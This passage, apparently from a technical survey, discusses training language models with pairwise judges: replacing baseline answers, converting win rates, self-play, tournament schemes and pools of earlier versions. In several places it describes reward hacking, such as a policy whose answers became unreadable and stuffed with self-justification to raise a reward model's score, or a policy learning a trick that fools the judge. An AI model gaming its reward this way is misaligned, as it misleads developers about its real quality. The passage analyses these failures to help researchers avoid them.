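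Replacing the baseline with the policy's own answers can also defeat a length limit measured from the baseline, such as Zhao and colleagues' allowance of 300 extra words. If the policy uses the full allowance each time, every replacement raises the limit by another 300 words. After three replacements, a 300-word library story could grow to 1,200 words without breaking the rule. The developer can avoid this by measuring the limit from the original baseline answer or setting it for each prompt.

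No language-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this kind of threshold with stored baseline answers. *OneReward* (2025), a related image-generation method, replaces the baseline without any test. It compares the policy's images with those from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, so the baseline improves a little at every step. *OneReward* argues that weak reference images make the comparisons too easy and may encourage reward hacking. The version with the moving baseline was competitive with the fixed one and used less memory, but it was not shown to train a better model.

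There is also evidence on how recent a replacement should be, though from a card game. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy worked slightly better than training against earlier versions. The paper suggests this is because older versions repeat mistakes the policy has already learned to exploit. It also notes that older opponents might make a policy more robust in a longer training run.

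### Does a moving baseline make training unstable?

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the baseline answers fixed. If the current policy generates the baseline answers, they improve whenever the policy does, so an answer of unchanged quality receives a lower reward than before. They argue that this makes the updates noisier and training less stable.

Their argument splits the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, into two parts. The first makes well-rewarded answers more probable. The second comes from the effect of the policy's parameters on the baseline answers, and is zero when those answers are fixed. But algorithms such as GRPO treat each reward as a constant and never calculate the second part, so the argument describes the objective better than it describes the actual training updates.

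GRPO also removes much of the shift in rewards. If a stronger baseline lowers every reward in a group by 0.2, the mean falls by 0.2 as well, and the advantages stay the same. In the same paper's experiments, comparing the policy's answers with one another worked about as well as comparing them with fixed answers.

PPO is more sensitive to a change of baseline answer because of its value model. Suppose the value model has learned to predict a win rate of 95 percent, and a new baseline answer cuts the true rate to 50 percent. Until the value model adjusts, it overestimates the reward by 0.45 on average, and even decent answers score below its prediction. Giving the value model the baseline answer as an input, as Xu and colleagues do, would help. So would replacing the baseline answers for a few prompts at a time, as in Lei and colleagues' schedule.

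Changing the baseline may also require changing the judge. Reflection collected fresh human ratings every two weeks and found that, as Beam improved, people cared less about how fully an answer covered the question and more about whether it stayed focused. A judge tuned on early comparisons could therefore keep rewarding coverage after people had stopped caring much about it.

### Comparing win rates before and after a change

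Win rates against different baseline answers are not comparable. If the recorded rate drops from 95 to 60 percent when the baseline answers are replaced, the policy may not have changed. The developer should log the baseline answer used in each comparison and, at every replacement, measure the same policy against the old answers and the new ones.

That overlap allows a rough conversion between win rates against the two baselines. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 95 percent win rate against the old baseline is a lead of 2.94 in log-odds, and 60 percent against the new one is a lead of 0.41, so the new baseline is 2.54 points stronger. If the policy later wins 75 percent of comparisons with the new baseline, a lead of 1.10, it should beat the old one about 97 percent of the time. The conversion is less reliable when either win rate is close to 100 percent, because a small error in the rate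 then becomes a large error in log-odds.

A chain of replacements also allows a direct test of progress. Suppose baseline B beats baseline A 75 percent of the time, and the policy beats B 75 percent of the time. Each step has odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of the policy beating A should be 9 to 1:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 9, \qquad \frac{9}{1+9} = 90\%$$

The developer can store A's answers and measure how often the policy beats them. If the policy beats A only 75 percent of the time, it has learned to beat B without getting further ahead of A. If each of the three win rates is measured on 500 separate prompts, a shortfall of more than about four points is unlikely to be due to chance.

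A shortfall doesn't always mean that the judge's preferences are circular, because progress can be uneven across prompts. Suppose that each of two rounds of training makes the policy beat its previous version every time on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest. Its win rate over the previous version is then 75 percent in each round. If both rounds improved the same half, the final policy beats A 75 percent of the time, and if they improved different halves, it beats A every time. Separate win rates for different kinds of prompt would show where the policy improved.

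The test also becomes less useful as the chain grows. After four replacements of this kind, the policy should beat the first baseline 98.8 percent of the time, so a real shortfall is hard to detect. Comparing the policy with the baseline two steps back keeps the expected win rate at 90 percent. Held-out baselines from other models are still necessary, because every version in the chain may share the same flaw.

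Reflection kept versions of its model comparable by measuring them on a scale separate from the training baseline. It compared each version with six opponents, from weak to strong, on 455 open-ended prompts, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Comparisons with the strong opponents can still separate good versions after comparisons with the weak ones have stopped being informative. The final model's rating implied a 56.5 percent win rate against the open model GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred it in 56.3 percent of comparisons. This agreement is encouraging, but its closeness is partly luck, because the human figure has a margin of error of about six points either way if the raters saw the usual 200 to 300 prompts.

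Models can be added to an Elo scale while keeping its ratings comparable. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so adding models can shift every model's rating unless the evaluator holds something constant. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a benchmark of language models playing games, fixed the average rating of a group of models when the benchmark expanded from 23 models to 39. None of the original models moved by more than one place in the ranking of that group.

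Public benchmarks have had to replace their baselines for the same reason developers have. AlpacaEval first compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then switched to GPT-4 Turbo for version 2.0. Arena-Hard began with an early version of GPT-4, and its second version uses o3-mini for most prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. In both cases, scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

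Even the version number may not identify the baseline. Wang and colleagues report scores of up to 11.2 percent on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. They describe a set of 500 prompts, while the version that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied has 750. Their scores are useful for comparing the training methods within the paper, but not for comparing its models with others on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

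## Comparing the model with its own samples and earlier versions

A developer who replaces the baseline answer more and more often eventually arrives at self-play, where the policy competes with itself. Its opponent then improves as fast as the policy, and nobody has to decide when to replace it.

### Why the win rate stays near 50 percent

Suppose the judge compares every pair among the policy's eight library stories. The 28 comparisons produce 28 wins, with a tie counting as half a win for each story, so on average a story wins half of its seven comparisons, however well the policy writes. If the judge always prefers the better story, the best story beats all seven others and the worst beats none, which gives them advantages of +1.53 and −1.53. If every story then improves by four points, the verdicts and advantages stay the same, even though all eight improved stories would beat the old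 baseline story.

*Search Self-play* (2025) compares a fixed opponent with an improving one in a related setting, where one model writes search questions and another answers them. When only the answering model trained, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9. When both trained, the answering model's reward dipped as the questions became harder, and the final system had the highest average score. Because the opponent writes questions rather than competing answers, the result supports the general principle of training against an improving opponent more than it supports any particular reward.

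The drawback is that the average reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) noted this about their own training curves in *Tournament-GRPO* and measured progress on a separate benchmark instead.

### What the policy learns from its own samples

It may seem odd that a policy can learn from a win rate that never moves. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, explains why it can. Let c(y, y′) be +1 if the judge prefers answer y to answer y′, −1 if it prefers y′ and 0 for a tie. With K answers in a group, each answer's advantage is its average verdict against the others:

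$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} c(y_i, y_j), \qquad W_{\pi}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[c(y,y')\big]$$

The second expression, W, is the average verdict that an answer would get against everything the policy might write. The derivation has three steps:

1. Once y_i is given, the other answers are independent draws from the same policy. Each comparison therefore has an expected value of W(y_i), and so does their average.
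2. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the answer's log probability. The expected update is therefore the average of W(y) ∇log π(y) over the policy's answers.
3. Now freeze a copy of the current policy and let only the original change. The original's average verdict against the copy is the sum of π(y)W(y) over all answers. Because ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient of that sum is the expression from step 2.

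On average, then, comparing samples within a group improves the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The effect is the same as using a vast number of the current policy's answers as baselines for one step and then replacing them all. The win rate against the copy starts at 50 percent, but its slope there isn't zero.

In self-play, the slope shrinks as the policy's answers become alike. If the policy writes a good story with probability q and a bad one otherwise, the slope is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99. Self-play therefore stops being informative when the policy's own answers no longer differ in quality, whereas a fixed baseline answer stops being informative once the policy almost always beats it.

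Yu proves that if each answer has a definite quality, the expected updates stop only when everything the policy writes is equally good. If a better answer exists and the policy starts to write it occasionally, the updates make it more probable. But in 3.2 percent of 200,000 random examples, the best answers temporarily became less probable because a common second-best answer was gaining probability faster.

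Counting wins also ignores how badly an answer loses. Yu compares a safe action that always scores 0 with a risky one that scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90 percent of comparisons, so the updates favour it even though its average score is −1.1. A win-or-lose verdict against a fixed baseline answer has the same weakness.

### One random sample as the baseline

*Writing-Zero*, from Alibaba's Quark team, uses the simplest form of self-play. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in the team's example, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary baseline. The judge critiques each answer alongside the baseline and scores both from 0 to 10. An answer earns +1 if it scores higher than the baseline and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm uses these rewards directly as the advantages, without subtracting the group mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

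The *Writing-Zero* team decided against baselines from earlier rounds for two reasons. The older answers would soon become too weak, and finding the best ones in a round would require a separate model to score them, because the team's judge only compares pairs. The team reports no run with older answers to test these arguments.

A random baseline is fair on average but not within a group. If the judge ranks answers consistently, the temporary baseline is equally likely to hold any of the 16 places. One time in eight it is the best or worst of its group, so all the other answers lose or all win. The team's filter would remove these groups along with other lopsided ones, keeping about 56 percent of groups, and this share would not fall as the policy improved. In the remaining groups, a middling story would still earn +1 or −1 purely by chance, depending on whether the baseline was weak or strong.

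The results against a conventional reward model are good but hard to interpret. The team trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with each method. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the responses to the 211 requests in the team's own Writing Testset.

| Model | Writing Testset | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Conventional reward model with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
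| Writing-Zero | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Writing-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| The same, conventional reward model with GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| The same, Writing-Zero's method | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. The team attributes the 8.87 to reward hacking, because that policy's answers had become largely unreadable. The policy also wrote an average of 417 units of self-justification per answer, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero. Reward hacking is a convincing explanation for the base model, but the conventional reward also led on WritingBench when training began from the writing-tuned model, and the team doesn't suggest that this score was inflated.

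On 166 requests, human raters compared the two policies that started from the writing-tuned model. They preferred the one trained with Writing-Zero's method 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the Writing-Zero policy's win rate is 53 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

All these comparisons changed the judge and the algorithm together, so they can't show how much the random baseline contributed. The new judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model on the team's creative-writing pairs, at 57.5 percent against 64.7 percent. The new method's advantage must therefore have come from the judge being harder to exploit, from the algorithm, or from both. Running the same judge with a fixed baseline answer would have separated the judge's effect from the algorithm's.

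### How to arrange the comparisons

Comparing a group of answers with a single reference only divides them into winners and losers. If the reference is picked at random from a group of eight stories, an average of 10.5 of the 28 pairs contain one winner and one loser. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise *Writing-Zero* for this coarseness and test five ways of ranking a group more finely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips using search tools, with eight attempts per request. The judge saw each pair in both orders.

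| Arrangement | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded draw | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

In the Swiss system, each round pairs answers with similar records. In double elimination, an answer drops out after two defeats. The seeded tournament first compares every answer with a reference answer that the policy generates by always choosing its most probable next token. It then uses those results to keep the strongest answers apart in the early rounds, so that a good answer doesn't rank low just because it faced the best one first.

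Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeding is nearly as accurate as comparing all pairs and needs half the comparisons. That is plausible, but the test set has only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about three percentage points. The table clearly shows that every arrangement beat no training, but it is much weaker evidence for how the arrangements rank against each other.

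In the main experiment, their method won 41.8 percent of comparisons on travel planning, while GRPO with scores from the same judge models won 16.4 percent. On three writing benchmarks, their method averaged 80.3 out of 100 and GRPO averaged 73.6. However, the scoring judge was given only the final answer, while the comparing judge was also given the reasoning and the tool calls, so some of the gain may come from that extra information.

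Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner test, since their runs differed only in how the judge's feedback became a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports from web searches, with eight reports per request. After one pass through the data, comparing all pairs of reports gave a benchmark score of 46.25, while five methods based on scores gave between 35.95 and 42.79. After the second pass, the best of the five, which standardises each scoring criterion separately before summing them, had caught up, with 50.71 against 50.57 for comparing pairs. The other four were still at 41.20 or below.

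Their own method runs knockout tournaments. The judge compares random pairs, and each winner gets a point and advances. Seven comparisons produce a champion. The method can repeat the tournament with a new draw and add up the points.

| Comparisons within the group | Judge calls per request | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
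| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| All pairs once | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

Three tournaments gave the best score after the first pass and the worst after the second, although repeating the tournament should only make the ranking more reliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best number of tournaments depends on the stage of training. Variation between runs explains the pattern at least as well, and if that variation is around five points, it is as large as the gap between using tournaments and comparing all pairs. The model that judged during training also graded the main results, although the paper reports gains with other judges too.

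For a group of eight answers, 14 well-chosen comparisons are probably enough, and comparing all 28 pairs is a safe choice if the developer can run that many. The choice matters more for larger groups, because comparing all pairs of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while a seeded tournament takes 30.

### Does the moving target matter?

Wang and colleagues' argument against moving baselines, described earlier, splits the gradient into a part that improves the policy's answers and a part that comes from the changing opposition. In pure self-play, the policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, so the two parts cancel exactly and the full gradient provides no training signal. GRPO calculates only the first part, which is the gradient against a frozen copy of the policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same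 conclusion from a more general theorem. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the group's average reward, but GRPO still trains the policy to produce answers that beat the others in the group.

Subtracting the group mean also removes any shift shared by all the rewards in a group, but *Writing-Zero* doesn't subtract it. A strong temporary baseline therefore lowers every reward in its group, and this effect averages out only over many groups.

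The experiments in *RRC* allow a rough test of the argument. In one version the judge compared all pairs among the policy's eight answers, and in the other it compared each answer with eight fixed ones. The policy either reasoned before answering or answered directly.

| Policy, judge size and mode | AlpacaEval 2, own samples | AlpacaEval 2, fixed answers | WildBench, own samples | WildBench, fixed answers |
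|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B, reasoning | 36.4 | 35.8 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama, 3B, direct | 33.1 | 32.8 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama, 8B, reasoning | 38.7 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
| Llama, 8B, direct | 34.6 | 35.2 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen, 3B, reasoning | 33.2 | 34.5 | 51.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen, 3B, direct | 34.8 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 49.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, both versions average 35.1 percent. On WildBench, the version with fixed answers leads in five of six cases, by 1.2 points on average. Even if that lead is real, it doesn't show that a moving target does harm, because the version with fixed answers also had more comparisons, 64 per prompt against 28.

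Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on a validation set, so their results would not show whether self-play became unstable late in a run. Still, the moving target alone is little reason for a developer to avoid self-play.

Self-play was slower, even though it used fewer comparisons. With the larger judge, training took 13.2 hours with the policy's own samples and 10.6 hours with the fixed answers. One possible reason is that the judge has to wait for both answers in a self-play pair, but can compare an answer with stored text as soon as the policy finishes writing it.

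### When the samples become alike

Zhang and colleagues observed that a policy's attempts at the same task become more similar as it improves. When a judge scored these attempts one at a time, the random error in its scores was about as large as the differences between the attempts. Their remedy is to compare attempts directly, which helps if the judge notices small differences more reliably when it sees both answers.

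But ranking can also exaggerate small differences. *ArenaRL* turns ranks into evenly spaced rewards, so the advantages of eight ranked stories always run from +1.53 to −1.53, even if the stories are equally good and their order is luck. It partly helps to reward each story by the share of rivals it beats and not divide by the standard deviation. That share has a standard deviation of 0.33 in a clearly ordered group and about 0.19 when every verdict is a coin toss, so updates based on luck are smaller.

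A judge's errors do less harm when the two answers it compares are similar. Yu proves that if the errors are concentrated on similar pairs, the updates still move toward better answers on average. In simulated control tasks, reversing a quarter of the verdicts at random made training collapse, but the same number of errors on similar pairs hardly affected it.

Such errors still waste comparisons, and training can go wrong if most pairs are close in quality. Yu also trained a policy on a landing task with a language model as the judge. The policy landed far less often than one trained on perfect comparisons, because nearly all the early attempts were similar failures and the judge could hardly tell them apart. Comparing each attempt with a fixed one of middling quality wouldn't have helped, since every early attempt would have lost.

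A developer might add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group to keep the stories varied, but GRPO weakens it. When one story is unusual, the others also differ more from the group, so their rewards rise too, and so does the group mean that GRPO subtracts. Gao and colleagues show that a bonus based on pairwise differences keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight in a group of K answers, which is 3/7 in a group of eight and zero in a group of two. If the bonus is a simple one that treats both answers in a pair alike, multiplying it by 7/3 restores its intended weight in groups of eight.

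Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it causes in the whole group's reward. On a test of varied writing, a 9-billion-parameter model collapsed to similar answers in every GRPO training run, while Team-GRPO kept its answers varied. The developer should use this method only for the bonus. Wins within a group add up to a constant, so crediting an answer with its effect on the total would cancel the reward for winning.

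### Going round in circles

Self-play can keep changing the policy without improving it if the judge's preferences are circular. Take the three library stories from earlier, where B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Suppose the policy writes A 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each. Counting identical stories as a tie, A wins 50 percent of comparisons, B wins 85 percent and C wins 15 percent, so the policy moves toward B. Once it writes B 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, C wins 85 percent, and the policy moves toward C. The same shift then leads it back to A. The policy's average win rate against itself is 50 percent throughout.

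Gao and colleagues describe this mathematically. Part of the update rotates instead of climbing, so there is no single quantity that training steadily increases. This can't happen with a fixed baseline, because the reward for each story never changes. The policy would settle on the story that beats the baseline, even if another story beats that one.

Cycles between whole models seem to be rare, since the study of 20 models described earlier found none. Circular verdicts within a group are easier to find and can be partly corrected. Wang and colleagues had the judge vote several times on each pair and looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest votes. Leaving out this correction lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.6 points with the smaller models and 1.9 with the larger ones. The correction makes each group's ranking consistent, but training on successive groups can still move the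 policy in a cycle.

### Drifting together

If all eight stories end with a long farewell, none of them loses a comparison because of it. Comparisons within a group can't discourage a flaw that every answer shares or reward a quality that none of them has. Comparing the stories with a better one from outside the group would reveal both the shared flaw and the missing quality.

A flaw spreads to all of a model's answers most easily when the reward ignores it. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on tasks with checkable answers. The rewards didn't require it to reply in the language of the request, and on a test of finding answers in Indian-language texts, the share of replies in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. Self-play with a judge that ignored language could end the same way, with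 every group of samples entirely in English and a win rate of exactly 50 percent.

Optimising against a judge can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't test. Raj and colleagues found that training an experimental version of the same model against their judge displaced some of its abilities. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, restored 81 percent of what was lost.

The risk should be greatest when the policy is also the judge. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and compared every pair several times in both orders. Each answer's reward depended on its wins. To limit length bias, the method counted only comparisons between answers of similar length and gave more credit to shorter winners. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37 to 59.90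 percent within a few dozen steps. Three other methods in which the model judged its own answers finished between 51.29 and 54.73 percent.

The gain is evidence because the test compared the model's answers with outside ones. But a few dozen steps may be too few for serious drift to develop. Ou and colleagues also rewarded the model's verdicts for agreeing with its overall ranking, and verdicts can be consistent without being good. If the model always preferred the more ornate story, its verdicts would agree perfectly with its ranking.

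Self-play therefore needs the held-out baselines described earlier even more than training against a fixed baseline answer does. The training win rate against a fixed answer at least shows whether the policy has changed, but in self-play it doesn't show even that.

### Earlier versions as opponents

Several methods from 2023 and 2024 used self-play between successive versions of a language model. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses circular preferences by searching for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example of the three library stories, that policy writes each story a third of the time. One of the method's algorithms trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the starting model, which keeps the opponent from drifting too far.

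The other methods work in rounds. In SPIN (2024), the model learns to distinguish human-written answers from those of its previous version, so it stops improving when it can no longer tell them apart. SPPO (2024) estimates how often each new answer beats the current policy's other answers and makes the frequent winners more probable. Direct Nash Optimization (2024) learns from ranked pairs that include the policy's own answers and those of a stronger model, so the policy can also learn from answers better than its own.

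Among later methods, *SPACE* (2025) builds on SPIN and makes it more stable with noise contrastive estimation, which learns to tell real data from artificial samples. *Writing-Zero*, *SERL*, *RRC* and the tournament methods instead compare fresh samples at every training step. They are simpler to run because they don't keep earlier versions of the model, but they lack the protection those versions can offer.

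That protection is against forgetting. Suppose the policy discovers a new kind of story that beats its current stories 60 percent of the time but beats those from an older version only 30 percent of the time. Its ordinary stories beat the older version 80 percent of the time. With only current samples as opponents, the new kind earns 0.60 and the ordinary kind 0.50, so the policy adopts it and loses ground that it had gained. If a share m of comparisons is against the older version, the expected rewards are

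$$\text{new} = 0.6(1-m) + 0.3m, \qquad \text{ordinary} = 0.5(1-m) + 0.8m$$

The ordinary story earns more than the new kind when m exceeds one sixth. When half the comparisons are against the older version, the ordinary story earns 0.65 and the new kind earns 0.45.

A mixture of opponents also slows circling. If the policy mostly writes story A, story B wins 85 percent of comparisons with current samples, but only 50 percent against a pool that contains A, B and C in equal shares. Drawing half the opponents from that pool lowers B's win rate to 67.5 percent. This halves B's margin over 50 percent, so the pull toward B is half as strong.

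Game-playing systems have used such pools for years. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II, kept frozen copies of its earlier agents. Its main agents played partly against current agents and partly against the frozen ones. They played more often against opponents that still beat them. Other agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. Many StarCraft strategies beat one another in circles, so forgetting how to beat earlier ones was a serious problem.

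This problem may be less serious elsewhere, and a pool has a drawback. In the card game Big 2, training against current opponents worked slightly better than training against earlier versions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* also reports results for an agent trained only against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. All the agents below used the same learning method.

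| Opponents during training | Win rate against Smart |
|---|---|
| Current version of the agent | 32.5% |
| Earlier versions of the agent | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 29.9% |

The agent that practised only against Smart did worse against Smart than the agent that had practised against itself. Practising against opponents of its own level seems to have helped more than familiarity with the test opponent. The gaps are small, though. The agent in the second row played only against earlier versions of itself, so the comparison doesn't test a mixture of earlier and current versions.

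For writing, keeping a pool of past versions takes little compute, because each version only has to answer the training prompts once and the developer can store the answers. The judge could then compare each new story mostly with others from its group and occasionally with a stored one. Versions that the policy always beats add little to the reward, so most of the stored answers should come from versions that still win sometimes.

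Comparing a model with its older versions can't correct a flaw they all share. It also doesn't protect against a new trick that fools the judge, because a policy that learns the trick beats every older version. Some of the stored answers should therefore come from other models or from people. If the judge already compares each story with seven rivals from its group, adding one outside answer takes one more call per story, and the win rate against it lets the developer track progress in a way that self-play alone can't.
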